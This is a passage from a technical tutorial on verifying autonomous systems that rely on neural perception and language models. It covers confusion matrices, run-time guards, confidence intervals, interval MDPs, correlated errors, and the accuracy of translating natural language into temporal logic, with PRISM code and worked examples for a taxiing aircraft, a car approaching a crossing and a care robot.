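To model the guard, Păsăreanu and colleagues gave each image a 0.821 probability of passing and recomputed both matrices from the images that passed.

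| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the right class | 62.39% | 65.78% |
| Heading in the right class | 69.99% | 76% |
| Leaves the taxiway within three moves | 0.0091 | 0.0040 |
| Turns too far within three moves | 0.017 | 0.0076 |

The two probabilities with the guard also come from working through the published model by hand. Accuracy rises by only three to six percentage points, but both risks fall by more than half. The guard happens to remove many of the most dangerous errors, cutting the rate at which TaxiNet reads a right heading as left from 10.7% to 4.8%. TaxiNet's accuracy on left headings hardly changes.

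The guard causes little delay in this model. The probability that it rejects ten pictures in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million, assuming each new picture of the same scene is independent of the last.

### Why detecting more pedestrians can make a car worse

Badithela and colleagues studied a car approaching a crossing. The car must stop there if a pedestrian is waiting, and must not stop if there is only another object or nothing. The perception component reports one of these three cases at each step, and the controller treats the report as true.

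In their first example, the network reads a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as another object with probability 2/15, and as an empty pavement with probability 3/15. Suppose the car starts at its top speed of 10 cells per step. It has to slow down for nine steps and then stop. The controller slows down for objects as well as for pedestrians, so in the first nine steps either reading will do, and only the final reading has to be exactly right:

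(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 0.0895

(The paper misplaces the decimal point and prints 0.895.) A car using a network that recognises two thirds of pedestrians in single images therefore stops correctly about 9% of the time. The loop that protected the aircraft makes the car less reliable, because the car has no time to recover from a wrong reading.

An obvious remedy is to raise the network's recall, the share of pedestrians it detects. This usually lowers its precision, the share of its pedestrian reports that are correct. Badithela and colleagues build a matrix from any recall r and precision p. In this matrix, the network detects a waiting pedestrian with probability r and reports one when there is none with probability r(1/p − 1)/2.

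In this example, the car has a top speed of 1 and can stop in a single step, so only the last reading matters. The two settings below are invented, and the results follow from the formula.

| Setting | Stops for a pedestrian | Drives on when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Recall 0.60, precision 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Recall 0.95, precision 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

If a pedestrian is waiting on one approach in ten, the car with lower recall behaves correctly on 93% of approaches and the car with higher recall on 71%. The car with higher recall behaves correctly more often only if pedestrians are waiting on more than about 45% of approaches.

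This result depends on counting a needless stop as a violation, just like a failure to stop. Needless stops can cause rear-end collisions, but few people would consider them as bad as driving past a waiting pedestrian. If the requirement covers only failures to stop for pedestrians, higher recall is better. So which network is safer depends on the requirement, and the two kinds of failure need separate bounds, as missing and unwanted calls did for the care robot.

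### Which confusion matrix to build

Test reports usually label a confusion matrix by the kind of object, but the controller may not use those distinctions. Suppose the care robot's network can tell a fall from a choking fit. In 100 real emergencies, it identifies the right kind in 90, identifies the wrong kind in 6, and detects no emergency in 4. Its accuracy is 90%, but the decision core uses only the belief "the resident is in distress", so the model should use 4% as the probability that this belief is missing in a real emergency.

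Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, make this a general rule. They label the matrix with the propositions the planner uses, such as "there is a pedestrian", and count once per image instead of once per object. If three people are waiting and the network detects one, the car stops, so the two people the network missed should not count as failures.

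In a test on street scenes from the nuScenes dataset, an older image detector, YOLOv3, found 31 of the 152 pedestrians within 10 metres of the car (20%). Counted by image, it reported a pedestrian in 27 of the 101 images that contained at least one (27%).

They also build a separate matrix for each 10-metre band of distance, and the model uses the one for the car's current distance from the crossing. A single matrix averages over objects at all distances, including far-off ones that the car will have many more chances to detect. Splitting the matrix by distance roughly doubled the computed probability of correct behaviour at low speeds.

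The probabilities were still low, at around 20% for a top speed of 1. The detector, which Badithela and colleagues chose to demonstrate the method, had been trained on a different dataset and used a single camera. The model also ignored tracking, which lets a car follow a pedestrian from one image to the next. With randomly generated matrices, the probability came close to 1 only when the detection rate for pedestrians exceeded 99%.

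*Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a chapter of Badithela's thesis, repeats the analysis with a stronger detector that uses laser scans. Its counts show that distance affects some classes much more than others:

| Distance | Pedestrians detected | Other objects detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 m | 64% | 90% |
| 11–20 m | 66% | 86% |
| 21–30 m | 62% | 77% |
| 31–40 m | 60% | 69% |

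The chapter also corrects a weakness in the proposition labels. A laser scanner covers every direction, so each distance band forms a ring around the car. If one pedestrian is ahead and another is behind, detecting only the one behind makes "there is a pedestrian" true for the whole ring. The matrix then records a success, although the car may hit the pedestrian ahead.

The remedy is to cut each ring into patches about as wide as a car and count each patch separately. Within 10 metres, the detector correctly labelled 72% of the rings that contained only pedestrians, but only 65% of such patches. The computed probability that the car stops for a pedestrian was highest with rings, lower with patches, and lowest with object classes.

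Coarser labels therefore do not always give a more accurate answer. Counting every object makes the car look worse than it is, and counting whole rings makes it look better than it is. An engineer should divide space the same way the planner does when making decisions, because an error matters only if it can change a decision.

### Designing the controller around the errors

So far the model has only measured how well a fixed controller handles errors. Once engineers know the error rates, they can also look for a controller that handles errors better. The care robot example already involved such a choice, since asking twice reduced unwanted calls but left more people without help.

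*Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepDECS, a method that automates the search. The engineer first models the system as if perception were perfect and leaves the controller's decisions as parameters. DeepDECS then adds two variables, the network's estimate and the results of any checks on the image. The true state stays in the model, but the controller, like the care robot's decision core, cannot use it.

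The checks are similar to TaxiNet's guard, except that DeepDECS does not have to discard the images that fail. It splits the test set by the result of the check and builds a confusion matrix for each part. Of the 1,972 TaxiNet images of an aircraft heading right, the network misread 211 as left. The guard passed 76 of these and rejected 135. Dividing by 1,972 gives probabilities of 0.039 for a misreading that passes and 0.068 for one that fails. A controller that receives both the reading and the result of the check could turn when the reading passes and slow down when it fails.

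DeepDECS then searches for parameter values that satisfy every constraint, such as a probability of at least 0.75 that a robot finishes its mission without a collision. Of the resulting controllers, it keeps those that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other controller does better on one objective, such as mission time, without doing worse on another. Calinescu and colleagues used the method in simulation for a mobile robot that must avoid collisions and a car that must keep its driver attentive.

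A search limited to the care robot's two versions, asking once and asking twice, would return both, because neither is better on both counts. If the engineer requires the probability of a missing call to be at most 0.1, only the version that asks once remains, because asking twice gives 0.134.

### Working out what the network must satisfy

An engineer may need a requirement for the perception component before anyone has trained it. The thesis chapter derives one from the desired probability of correct behaviour. It generates many confusion matrices, computes the probability of correct behaviour for each, and fits a straight line below the results. For pedestrians, the line is 1.58 × detection rate − 0.622, for detection rates of at least 0.6.

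The chapter sets a target for the whole car of 0.99 × (1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance to the crossing, from 1 to 10 units, so the target is stricter at short distances. To meet it, the network needs a detection rate of at least 1.02 − 0.063d or 0.6, whichever is higher. That is about 96% of pedestrians at distance 1 and 70% at distance 5. If a unit is a metre, as in the chapter's other experiments, the laser detector's 64% would be too low at distances under about 6 metres. This formula is based on sampled matrices, so a network with an unusual pattern of errors might need a higher rate.

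In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) derive a requirement without probabilities. They leave the camera and the network out of the model and compute the weakest assumption that keeps the system safe, meaning the one that rules out only the sequences of estimates that would make it unsafe.

The method first checks whether the system is safe with perfect perception, to find any faults in the controller. An algorithm then marks the states that violate the safety property and works backwards, marking every state from which no estimate could prevent a violation. The assumption consists of all sequences of estimates that avoid the marked states.

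The probabilistic TaxiNet model above is small enough to do this by hand for the 35-degree limit. The network can give 15 different estimates, each combining one of five positions with one of three headings. When the aircraft is heading right, the only fatal action is another right turn, and five of the 15 estimates, including "on the line and heading left", lead the controller to make one. Another five are fatal when the aircraft is heading left, and none is fatal when it is heading straight. To keep the aircraft within the limit, the network therefore only has to avoid the five fatal estimates for each of those two headings, whatever other errors it makes. Developers can test and train a network directly against such a list.

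Păsăreanu and colleagues also propose using the assumption as a monitor while the system runs. The assumption depends on the true heading, which the system cannot access, so they compute a stricter version that refers only to the estimates. In a deterministic model like TaxiNet's, this can work because the starting position and the sequence of estimates determine every command, and the commands determine where the aircraft is.

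The guarantee from such a monitor does not depend on measured error rates, so it holds even if the network performs much worse than it did in testing. But it does require the aircraft to move as the model predicts, and a wet taxiway or a gust of wind could prevent that. The monitor may also reject many harmless estimates. The researchers therefore use the network's measured error rates to compute how often the network would violate the assumption, which gives developers an idea of how often the monitor would interrupt the aircraft.

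## Small test sets and errors that are not independent

The calculation that gives the care robot a failure rate of 0.088 treats 4% and 5% as the true error rates of its networks, but testers can only estimate those rates from a limited number of trials. It also multiplies the rates, which is correct only if one error does not make another more likely. Either problem can make the result wrong even if the robot works in exactly the conditions of the tests.

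### The range around a measured rate

Suppose the testers ran 200 trials to estimate each error rate, and the perception component missed 8 cases of distress while the language model misread 10 consents as refusals. A perception component with a true miss rate of 3% or 6% could easily have produced the same 8 misses.

A Clopper-Pearson interval gives the range of true rates that fit such a result. Its upper limit is the rate at which eight misses or fewer would have a probability of only 2.5%. This is the p that solves

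Σ C(200, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.025, with i running from 0 to 8,

where C(200, i) is the number of ways to pick i trials out of 200. The solution is 7.7%. The lower limit, 1.7%, is the rate at which eight misses or more would have a probability of 2.5%. If testers repeated the whole test many times with new cases, at least 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate.

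| Error | Count | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress missed | 8 of 200 | 4% | 1.7% to 7.7% |
| Consent read as refusal | 10 of 200 | 5% | 2.4% to 9.0% |

With both rates at their upper limits, the probability that a resident who wants help gets no call is 1 − 0.923 × 0.910 = 0.160, nearly twice the original figure. The robot satisfied the requirement `P<=0.1` at the measured rates, but 400 trials are too few to support that claim. Even with 2,000 trials of each kind and the same error rates, the bound would be 0.107, and getting it just below 0.1 would take about 5,000 of each.

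As a model includes more rates, the chance grows that at least one interval misses the true value. With two 95% intervals, that chance can be as high as 10%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, keeps the overall chance of a miss to at most 5% by dividing that 5% among the intervals. Each of the robot's two rates then gets a 97.5% interval, with upper limits of 8.3% and 9.6%, and the failure bound rises to 0.171. TaxiNet's two confusion matrices have 34 entries in total, so each entry would need a confidence level of about 99.85%.

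An engineer who wants only a worst case does not need the correction for the 0.160. Each upper limit is too low in at most 2.5% of tests, so both are high enough in at least 95% of tests.

### Interval MDPs

Engineers can enter these ranges directly in the model. In an interval MDP, each transition has a lower and an upper limit in place of a single probability. Recent versions of PRISM accept a range wherever a probability can stand:

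```
[] step=0 & distress -> [0.923,0.983]:(b_distress'=true)&(step'=1)
                      + [0.017,0.077]:(step'=2);
[] step=1 & wish=1   -> [0.910,0.976]:(b_reply'=1)&(step'=2)
                      + [0.024,0.090]:(b_reply'=2)&(step'=2);
```

The query for a missing call now has a highest answer, 0.160, and a lowest, 0.041.

With two outcomes, the worst case sets the probability of the bad outcome to its upper limit. With three or more, the probabilities still have to add up to 1, so they cannot all take their worst values. In every round of value iteration, the model checker therefore ranks the possible next states by their current risk and gives each one its lower limit. It then hands out the remaining probability, starting with the riskiest state and filling each to its upper limit before moving to the next.

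Take a TaxiNet aircraft that is heading right, at a moment when the network has just placed it on the centre line. The heading estimate decides what the controller does next. The counts come from the 1,972 test images of a right heading:

| Heading read as | What happens | Images | 95% interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Turns right, past the limit | 211 | 9% to 12% | 12% |
| Straight | Keeps heading right | 744 | 36% to 40% | 39% |
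| Right | Turns back to straight | 1,017 | 49% to 54% | 49% |

The lower limits add up to 94%. Three of the remaining six percentage points bring the "left" reading to its upper limit, and the other three go to "straight".

The result can be too pessimistic, because the checker makes this choice separately in every state. TaxiNet's row for right headings applies at all five positions on the taxiway, but an interval model allows a different set of rates at each position, while the real network has a single set. A safety claim still holds, since the true rates are among those the checker considers, but a system may fail a requirement that it meets.

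### Errors that never occurred in the tests

TaxiNet never classified a left heading as right in 2,101 test images, so the Markov chain assigns this error a probability of 0. But a network with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000 would have about a 35% chance of making no such error on the same test.

The 95% upper limit for a zero count is 0.14%, the value of p for which (1 − p)²¹⁰¹ = 0.05. All of the 5% goes into the upper limit because the lower limit is 0. In general, n trials without an error give an upper limit of about 3/n, so testers need about 30,000 cases without an error to claim that it occurs less than once in 10,000 cases.

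An estimated error rate of zero matters more than a slightly inaccurate one, because it removes sequences of events from the model. If the aircraft is near the centre line and heading left, and the network reads the heading as right, the controller steers further left and the aircraft exceeds the permitted angle. The point estimates make this sequence impossible in the model.

Rows with few images leave more room for such errors. Păsăreanu and colleagues had only 398 images of an aircraft on the far left, and the network never placed it on the right of the line. The upper limit for the rate of this error is 0.75%. By the published rates, an aircraft on the far left that is heading straight has a 0.8% chance of leaving the taxiway on its next move. Setting the unobserved error to its upper limit raises this chance to 1.3%. The effect is negligible over a short run from the centre line, because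 the aircraft rarely gets that far to the left. It would matter more over a long run or if the aircraft started near the edge.

Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that a formal analysis of the network might prove that some of these errors are impossible. Such a proof would justify the zero, which no number of test images can do.

### Confidence intervals for the whole system

Păsăreanu and colleagues took the uncertainty into account with FACT, a tool that one of them, Radu Călinescu, had earlier developed with other researchers. FACT computes a confidence interval for the probability that the whole system satisfies a property. The engineer gives it a PCTL formula, a confidence level and a Markov chain in which letters replace the estimated probabilities. The counts from the confusion matrix come with each set of letters. Leaving out the bookkeeping variables, TaxiNet's row for right headings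 looks like this:

```
param double z = 744 211 1017;
[] he=2 -> z1:(he_est'=0) + z2:(he_est'=1) + (1-z1-z2):(he_est'=2);
```

FACT first derives an algebraic expression for the probability in question. For the care robot, this would be m + r − mr, where m is the miss rate and r is the rate of misread consents. FACT then computes confidence intervals for all the unknown rates together and searches within them for the smallest and largest values of the expression. Each letter has the same value wherever it appears, so FACT avoids the excess pessimism of the interval MDP.

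FACT takes much more computing time than PRISM. PRISM needs less than 0.1 seconds to find the probability that the guarded aircraft leaves the taxiway when N, the constant that limits the length of a run, is 30. FACT could not finish within two hours for any N above 4, which allows three moves. Even then, Păsăreanu and colleagues had to remove every transition with a zero count, because each one would have needed its own letter. At N = 3, the analysis took 141 seconds with those transitions and 6 seconds without them.

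They justified the removal by noting that the two versions gave almost the same interval. However, they could compare the versions only for the heading property, on the aircraft without the guard, and over two moves. An aircraft that starts on the centre line cannot move from the far left until its third move, so the comparison could not have shown any effect of the zeros in that row.

The intervals, at confidence levels from 95% to 99%, were narrower for the aircraft with the run-time guard. This is probably because its risks are lower, and small probabilities have narrower intervals for the same number of trials. The guard discards images, so the narrower intervals cannot come from having more data.

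At the measured rates, the main path off the taxiway has a probability of 0.0091. A rough hand calculation of the uncertainty from the test set, using a 95% interval for each matrix entry, gives a range of about 0.007 to 0.012. Correcting for all 34 entries would widen the range further, but 11,108 independent images are enough to determine the order of magnitude.

FACT also worked poorly for very small probabilities. Its intervals for the probability that the guard aborts the run should have widened steadily as the confidence level rose, but they did not. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that the optimisation software FACT relies on is the cause. They note that the intervals may still be valid, but wider than necessary at the lower confidence levels.

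### When one state in the model covers many in the world

A model checker needs a finite list of states, so a model may treat every distance from 10 to 20 metres from the crossing as one state. Suppose a network detects 95% of pedestrians at 10 metres and 75% at 20 metres. Test images spread evenly over that range would give a rate of about 85%, but a car that always decides at 20 metres has a detection rate of 75%. Collecting more images spread the same way would only narrow the confidence interval around 85%, which is the wrong rate for this car.

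Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Model Checking*, address both this mismatch and the shortage of data. Earlier methods dealt only with the shortage of data or assumed that their models were conservative. Cleaveland and colleagues treat the perception component as a black box and build an interval MDP from test results, using confidence intervals designed for the purpose. They prove that the model is conservative with a probability that the user chooses. If the user chooses 95% and a new model is built from each of many collections of test data, at least 95% of those models should allow for the real system's behaviour.

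An engineer who uses such a model should report two probabilities. In the statement "the car fails to brake in at most 2% of approaches, with 95% confidence", the 2% is a limit on the failure rate and the 95% is a measure of how far to trust the data behind it. The two should stay separate because, if the data happen to be unrepresentative, the 2% may be wrong for every car on every approach.

Cleaveland and colleagues tried the method on automatic braking in the driving simulator CARLA, using YOLO11, a much newer relative of the YOLOv3 detector in the pedestrian experiments. Because the images were simulated, the experiment is better evidence that the method works with a modern detector than of how often a real car would fail to brake.

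### One cause behind several errors

All of these intervals assume that errors occur independently. Suppose an engineer programs the care robot to look a second time whenever the first look finds no distress. If the two looks are independent, the robot misses both times with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. The chance that a resident who wants help gets no call falls from 0.088 to

1 − 0.9984 × 0.95 = 0.052

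But if the camera missed the resident because a blanket covered them, it will probably miss them again a second later. In the extreme case, the second look fails whenever the first does, so the failure rate stays at 0.088. The second look then doesn't help, even though each look on its own still has the 4% miss rate that the testers measured.

The figure of 0.179¹⁰ for TaxiNet's risk of aborting after ten rejected pictures in a row rests on the same assumption. If one rejection in a hundred has a lasting cause, such as water on the lens, and the guard then rejects every later picture, the probability of an abort is at least 0.179 × 0.01 = 0.0018, more than 50,000 times as high. Aborting may be the right outcome, since an aircraft with water on its lens ought to stop, but it would be wrong to tell an airport that aborts will almost never happen.

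Clustered errors help a system that needs every reading to be good, though they hurt one that needs only one good reading out of several. The car approaching the crossing at top speed needed nine acceptable readings and then an exactly correct one. With independent errors, it stopped properly 9% of the time. If the network's first reading of a pedestrian persisted through the whole approach, the car would stop properly in 10/15, or 67%, of cases.

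Dependence between the care robot's two networks matters little for a missing call because the robot needs both of them to work. If their overall error rates stay at 4% and 5%, the probability that at least one goes wrong cannot exceed 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09, even if noise or poor light makes their errors coincide more or less often than chance. That is barely above the 0.088 calculated by assuming independence. Engineers with little time to measure dependence should measure it in the backups, such as second looks, spare sensors and repeated questions.

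### Adding a hidden condition

The model can include a shared cause of errors as another fact, one that the decision core cannot read. It draws the value of this fact at random at the start of each episode, and the error rates depend on that value.

Suppose a blanket covers the resident in one episode out of ten. The perception component misses 31% of covered residents and 1% of the others, which gives the same overall rate as before: 0.1 × 0.31 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.04. The following lines replace the care robot's single sensing command and allow two looks:

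```
  covered : bool init false;   // a fact; no rule of the core reads it
  look    : [0..3] init 0;     // 0 = condition not drawn yet

  [] step=0 & look=0 -> 0.1:(covered'=true)&(look'=1)
                      + 0.9:(look'=1);
  [] step=0 & look>0 & look<3 & !covered ->
         0.99:(b_distress'=true)&(step'=1) + 0.01:(look'=look+1);
  [] step=0 & look>0 & look<3 & covered ->
         0.69:(b_distress'=true)&(step'=1) + 0.31:(look'=look+1);
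  [] step=0 & look=3 -> (step'=2);
```

Given the blanket, the two looks are independent, so both miss with probability 0.31² = 0.096. Without it, both miss with probability 0.01² = 0.0001. The weighted average is 0.0097, six times the figure for fully independent looks.

| Two looks | Both miss | Resident gets no call |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0016 | 0.052 |
| Blanket in one episode out of ten | 0.0097 | 0.059 |
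| Same cause always spoils both | 0.04 | 0.088 |

If nobody knows how often residents use a blanket, the engineer can turn the model into an MDP in which blanket use is a nondeterministic choice. The worst-case failure probability is then 1 − (1 − 0.096) × 0.95 = 0.141. This is also the actual failure rate for someone who always sleeps under a blanket, and it can't be inferred from the average of 0.059.

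The method works only if the chosen condition accounts for the dependence. *The missing link* (2021), a study of safety arguments for perception in automated driving, gives an example of how this can fail. A car waiting to turn left estimates the speed of an oncoming vehicle from its position in successive frames. Repeated position errors may make the car misjudge the speed and turn into the vehicle's path. When rain causes the errors, *The missing link* treats them as independent, given that it is raining. When the oncoming vehicle's reflective paint causes them, the problem recurs in every frame. The model therefore needs a condition with a higher error rate for rain, and one that produces errors throughout the sequence for the paint. Drawing a new error for each frame in the paint case would again make a long run of errors look almost impossible.

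An engineer could add conditions indefinitely, so it helps to start from the harm. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2025) adapt fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of causes, to include sequences of perception errors. Their method starts with a dangerous action by the vehicle and works backwards to the error sequences that would lead to it. They also sort the conditions of a driving scenario by their causal role. Only conditions that make one of the dangerous sequences more likely need to be in the model. The blanket belongs there because it can cause two misses in a row, but a condition that slightly increases isolated misses could stay in the average.

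*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) takes a similar step for a whole vehicle. It extends a model that combines road hazards with faults in perception and in safety monitors. Earlier work by the same team used the model to compute the likelihood of a fatal accident for one operating condition. The extended model covers a set of conditions from the vehicle's operational design domain, which lists the circumstances the vehicle is meant to handle.

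### Errors that last for several frames

A blanket may stay in place for the whole episode, but other causes of error are temporary. A person walks behind a pillar and comes out again, or the sun shines into the camera until the vehicle turns. The chance of an error in one frame then depends on whether the previous frame had one.

Samal, Walton and colleagues (2023), in *A Markovian Error Model for False Negatives in DNN-based Perception-Driven Control Systems*, model missed detections so that an error in one frame makes errors in the next frames likely. They argue that independent errors are a poor assumption for control, because the images in a video sequence are not independent. For the controller, a run of missed detections has much the same effect as a camera that takes fewer pictures. In tests on a drone-control simulator, their model predicted the drone's performance better than a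 model with independent errors.

The simplest version has two states. Suppose a camera takes ten frames a second and its network misses a person in 4% of frames overall. After a miss, the next frame is also a miss with probability 0.9. To keep the overall rate at 4%, a miss must follow a detection with probability 0.0042:

```
[] miss=0 -> 0.9958:(miss'=0) + 0.0042:(miss'=1);
[] miss=1 -> 0.1:(miss'=0) + 0.9:(miss'=1);
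```

The probability of ten misses in a row, starting from a randomly chosen frame, is 0.04 × 0.9⁹ = 0.0155. With independent errors it would be 0.04¹⁰, or about 1 in 100 trillion. A test on shuffled single images would give a 4% miss rate for both networks, even though the one whose errors are not independent regularly fails to detect a person for a full second.

For systems in continuous time, engineers can specify how quickly missed detections begin and end instead of giving a probability per frame. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) models missed detections this way, as a continuous-time Markov chain, and adds random noise to the measurements. It uses the combined model to prove that a class of automated vehicles remains stable and to design controllers for them. The proof concerns stability, so an engineer would still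 need to calculate the probability of a particular harm separately.

To estimate how long errors last, testers have to keep images in their original order and count how often one miss follows another. For the care robot, pairs of looks would be enough to show the blanket's effect. After a first miss, the second look would fail in 0.0097 / 0.04 = 24% of cases, compared with 4% if the looks were independent.

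Dependence between errors also reduces the effective size of the test set. Suppose the 200 distress trials were ten images each of 20 residents, and all eight misses came from one resident under a dark blanket. The data are then closer to one failure in 20 than to eight in 200. The Clopper-Pearson interval for one in 20 runs from 0.1% to 24.9%, and using its upper limit raises the bound on the probability of a missing call from 0.160 to 0.32.

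Most cases lie between these extremes. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent trials is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of images, m is the number of images per resident, and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same resident. With ten images per resident and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 images are equivalent to about 36 independent ones. Filming more residents would improve the estimate far more than taking more pictures of the same 20.

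## Measuring how often a language model mistranslates

Testers can measure the error rate of the care robot's language model much as they measure that of its camera, by giving it labelled examples and counting its mistakes. The labels are harder to get right, though, and a single misreading can produce several false beliefs. What counts as a mistake depends on whether the model only picks a belief from a list or writes a logical formula.

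### Picking a predicate and writing a formula

The care robot's language model picks a predicate from a short fixed list that includes "the resident consents" and "the resident refuses". A predicate is a statement that is true or false of the situation. The model makes an error when it picks a different predicate from the one the resident meant.

Other agents take instructions, and their language model has to turn each one into a formula. Suppose the resident says, "Don't call anyone until I've taken my pills." In linear temporal logic (LTL), which has the operators F, G and U of PCTL but no probabilities, a correct translation is:

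```
(!call U pills) | G !call
```

The robot makes no call before the resident has taken the pills, and none at all if they never do. A language model might write one of these instead:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `!call U pills` | No call before the pills, and the resident must take them eventually |
| `G !call` | No call ever, even after the pills |
| `G (pills -> F call)` | A call must follow the pills, and the robot may also call earlier |
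| `!call U pills)` | None, because a bracket has no partner |

Software immediately rejects the formula with the stray bracket. The others are well formed, so a planner would act on them, and people might not notice the errors until the robot behaved oddly. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists what can be wrong in a well-formed formula: the predicate, argument, temporal operator, time interval, logical scope or spatial relation.

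*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) counts a translation as correct if exactly the same traces (possible sequences of states) satisfy it and the reference formula. The program Spot can check this automatically. The test accepts `!F call` in place of `G !call` because both mean that no call ever happens. A plain text comparison would count this translation as an error.

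### Measured error rates

The fact that a formula is well-formed is weak evidence that it is correct. *LTLGuard* (2026) makes small language models follow the grammar of LTL and gives them relevant worked examples. With Mistral-7B, the share of well-formed formulas rose from 10% to 92.8%, but only 38.5% had the right meaning. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), about 70% of the system's well-formed formulas had the wrong meaning on instructions that the translator had to interpret in context.

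Other tests give much better results. Req2LTL, the system in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), breaks each requirement into parts before translating it. On three academic benchmarks, its output matched the reference text exactly in about 95% of cases.

| Translator | Tested in | Well formed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five examples | *NeuroNL2LTL* | 79.8% | 15.4% |
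| NeuroNL2LTL | *NeuroNL2LTL* | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| Mistral-7B with LTLGuard | *LTLGuard* | 92.8% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5.2, twenty examples | *SCP-NL2TL* | – | 52% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, fine-tuned | *SCP-NL2TL* | – | about 85% |
| T5, fine-tuned | *SCP-NL2TL* | – | about 98% |
| Req2LTL | *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* | – | 94.5–96.7% |

The rows use different test sets and logics, so their error rates can't be used to rank the models. Much of the difference between the rates probably comes from how familiar each model is with the test sentences. T5 is a small, old model, but its developers trained it for this kind of translation, whereas GPT-5.2 had to guess the benchmark's conventions from only twenty examples. Some of GPT-5.2's errors may come from the benchmark itself, in which Wang, Luo and colleagues found 114 instructions that appear with conflicting reference formulas. Longer,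 more complex instructions are also harder to translate. In signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits to LTL, GPT-5.2 got 42% of the simplest instructions wrong and 55% of the most complex. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so a new test might find lower error rates.

Picking predicates from a list may be no easier than writing formulas. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) tests the two tasks separately. The translators wrote formulas very successfully when they were given the propositions. They did notably worse at matching phrases to the right conditions in the world, even when the GPT models had a description of that world. The care robot's task may be easier because its list is much shorter than a list of everything in a scene, but its engineers would have to measure that.

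### A confusion matrix for replies

Engineers can't borrow any of these rates, because each agent has its own predicates and its own speakers. They have to collect replies, label each one with what the speaker meant, and count how the language model reads them. Suppose the care robot's testers do this and also let the model report that a reply is unclear:

| What the resident meant | Read as consent | Read as refusal | Read as unclear |
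|---|---|---|---|
| Consent (200 replies) | 186 | 10 | 4 |
| Refusal (200 replies) | 6 | 184 | 10 |

The row for refusals gives this command:

```
[] step=1 & wish=2 -> 0.03:(b_reply'=1)&(step'=2)
                    + 0.92:(b_reply'=2)&(step'=2)
                    + 0.05:(b_reply'=0)&(step'=2);
```

The core calls for help unless it believes that the resident has refused, so reading a refusal as unclear has the same effect as reading it as consent. The probability of a call despite a refusal rises from 0.029 to 0.96 × 0.08 = 0.077. Reading consent as unclear does no harm, because the robot calls anyway.

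The arithmetic is the same as for TaxiNet, but the test set is harder to build. TaxiNet's model had 15 combinations of position and heading, whereas nobody can list all the ways to refuse help, which include "no", "I'm fine, love" and "you'll only worry my daughter". The 3% of refusals read as consent is an average over the wordings the testers collected. Suppose the language model misreads 1% of direct refusals and 15% of indirect ones, and one refusal in seven is indirect. The average is 6/7 × 0.01 + 1/7 × 0.15 = 0.03, but for a resident who always refuses indirectly, the rate is 15%. Testers who make up the replies themselves will probably write too many direct ones.

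The labels are also less certain than instrument measurements of an aircraft's heading, because annotators have to infer what a speaker meant. If two annotators disagree about 5% of the replies, the choice of annotator could change the estimate by more than the 3% error rate they are trying to measure. Dropping the disputed replies makes the language model look better than it is, since those are likely to be the hard ones. Testers could ask the residents soon afterwards what they meant, or keep the disputed replies and calculate the error rate under each annotator's labels.

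One reply can set several beliefs. From "Don't ring my daughter, ring the doctor", the language model should extract a refusal and a consent. If it attaches the "don't" to the wrong person, it gets both wrong. As with the robot's two looks at a covered resident, multiplying the separate error rates would greatly underestimate how often both errors occur together. A joint matrix avoids this but needs 32 rows for five yes-or-no predicates. If there are too few replies to fill those rows, an engineer can add a hidden condition to the probabilistic model, such as whether the reply mixes a refusal with a request.

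### Asking the model again

Running the language model five times on the same reply and taking the majority answer may be an easy way to reduce mistranslations. If each run independently misread 3% of refusals as consent, the majority would misread only about 3 refusals in 10,000.

However, the runs are far from independent. Wang, Luo and colleagues had each instruction translated five times, with the model's randomness setting high enough for the answers to vary. On STL, 77.8% of the translations were wrong when the answers disagreed, but 37.5% were still wrong when they agreed. Given the overall error rate of 48%, the answers must have agreed on roughly three quarters of the instructions. Five independent answers with that error rate would all agree on at most about 6%.

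If repeated runs on the same reply disagree, that is therefore a useful warning of a mistranslation, but their agreement is only weak evidence that the translation is right. For the same reason, running 200 test replies five times each still gives 200 trials, not 1,000. Asking the resident again helps more than asking the model again, because the resident will probably use different words.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

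Checking thousands of translations by hand is slow, so testers often use a second language model to grade them. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) tests formulas about what groups of agents can achieve. A correct formula may use different names for the same propositions, so a purely formal comparison would not work and there was little choice but to use a model. The paper compares six graders with an expert audit and uses the one that agreed best with the experts. That grader was not one of the translators being tested, so it did not grade its own work.

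A grader makes errors of its own, and testers can correct for them if they know two rates. Sensitivity is the share of wrong translations that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of correct translations that it passes. Let e be the true error rate. The flagged translations consist of wrong ones that the grader caught and correct ones that it flagged by mistake:

flagged = sensitivity × e + (1 − specificity) × (1 − e)

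Collecting the terms with e gives:

flagged = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × e + (1 − specificity)

and so

e = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

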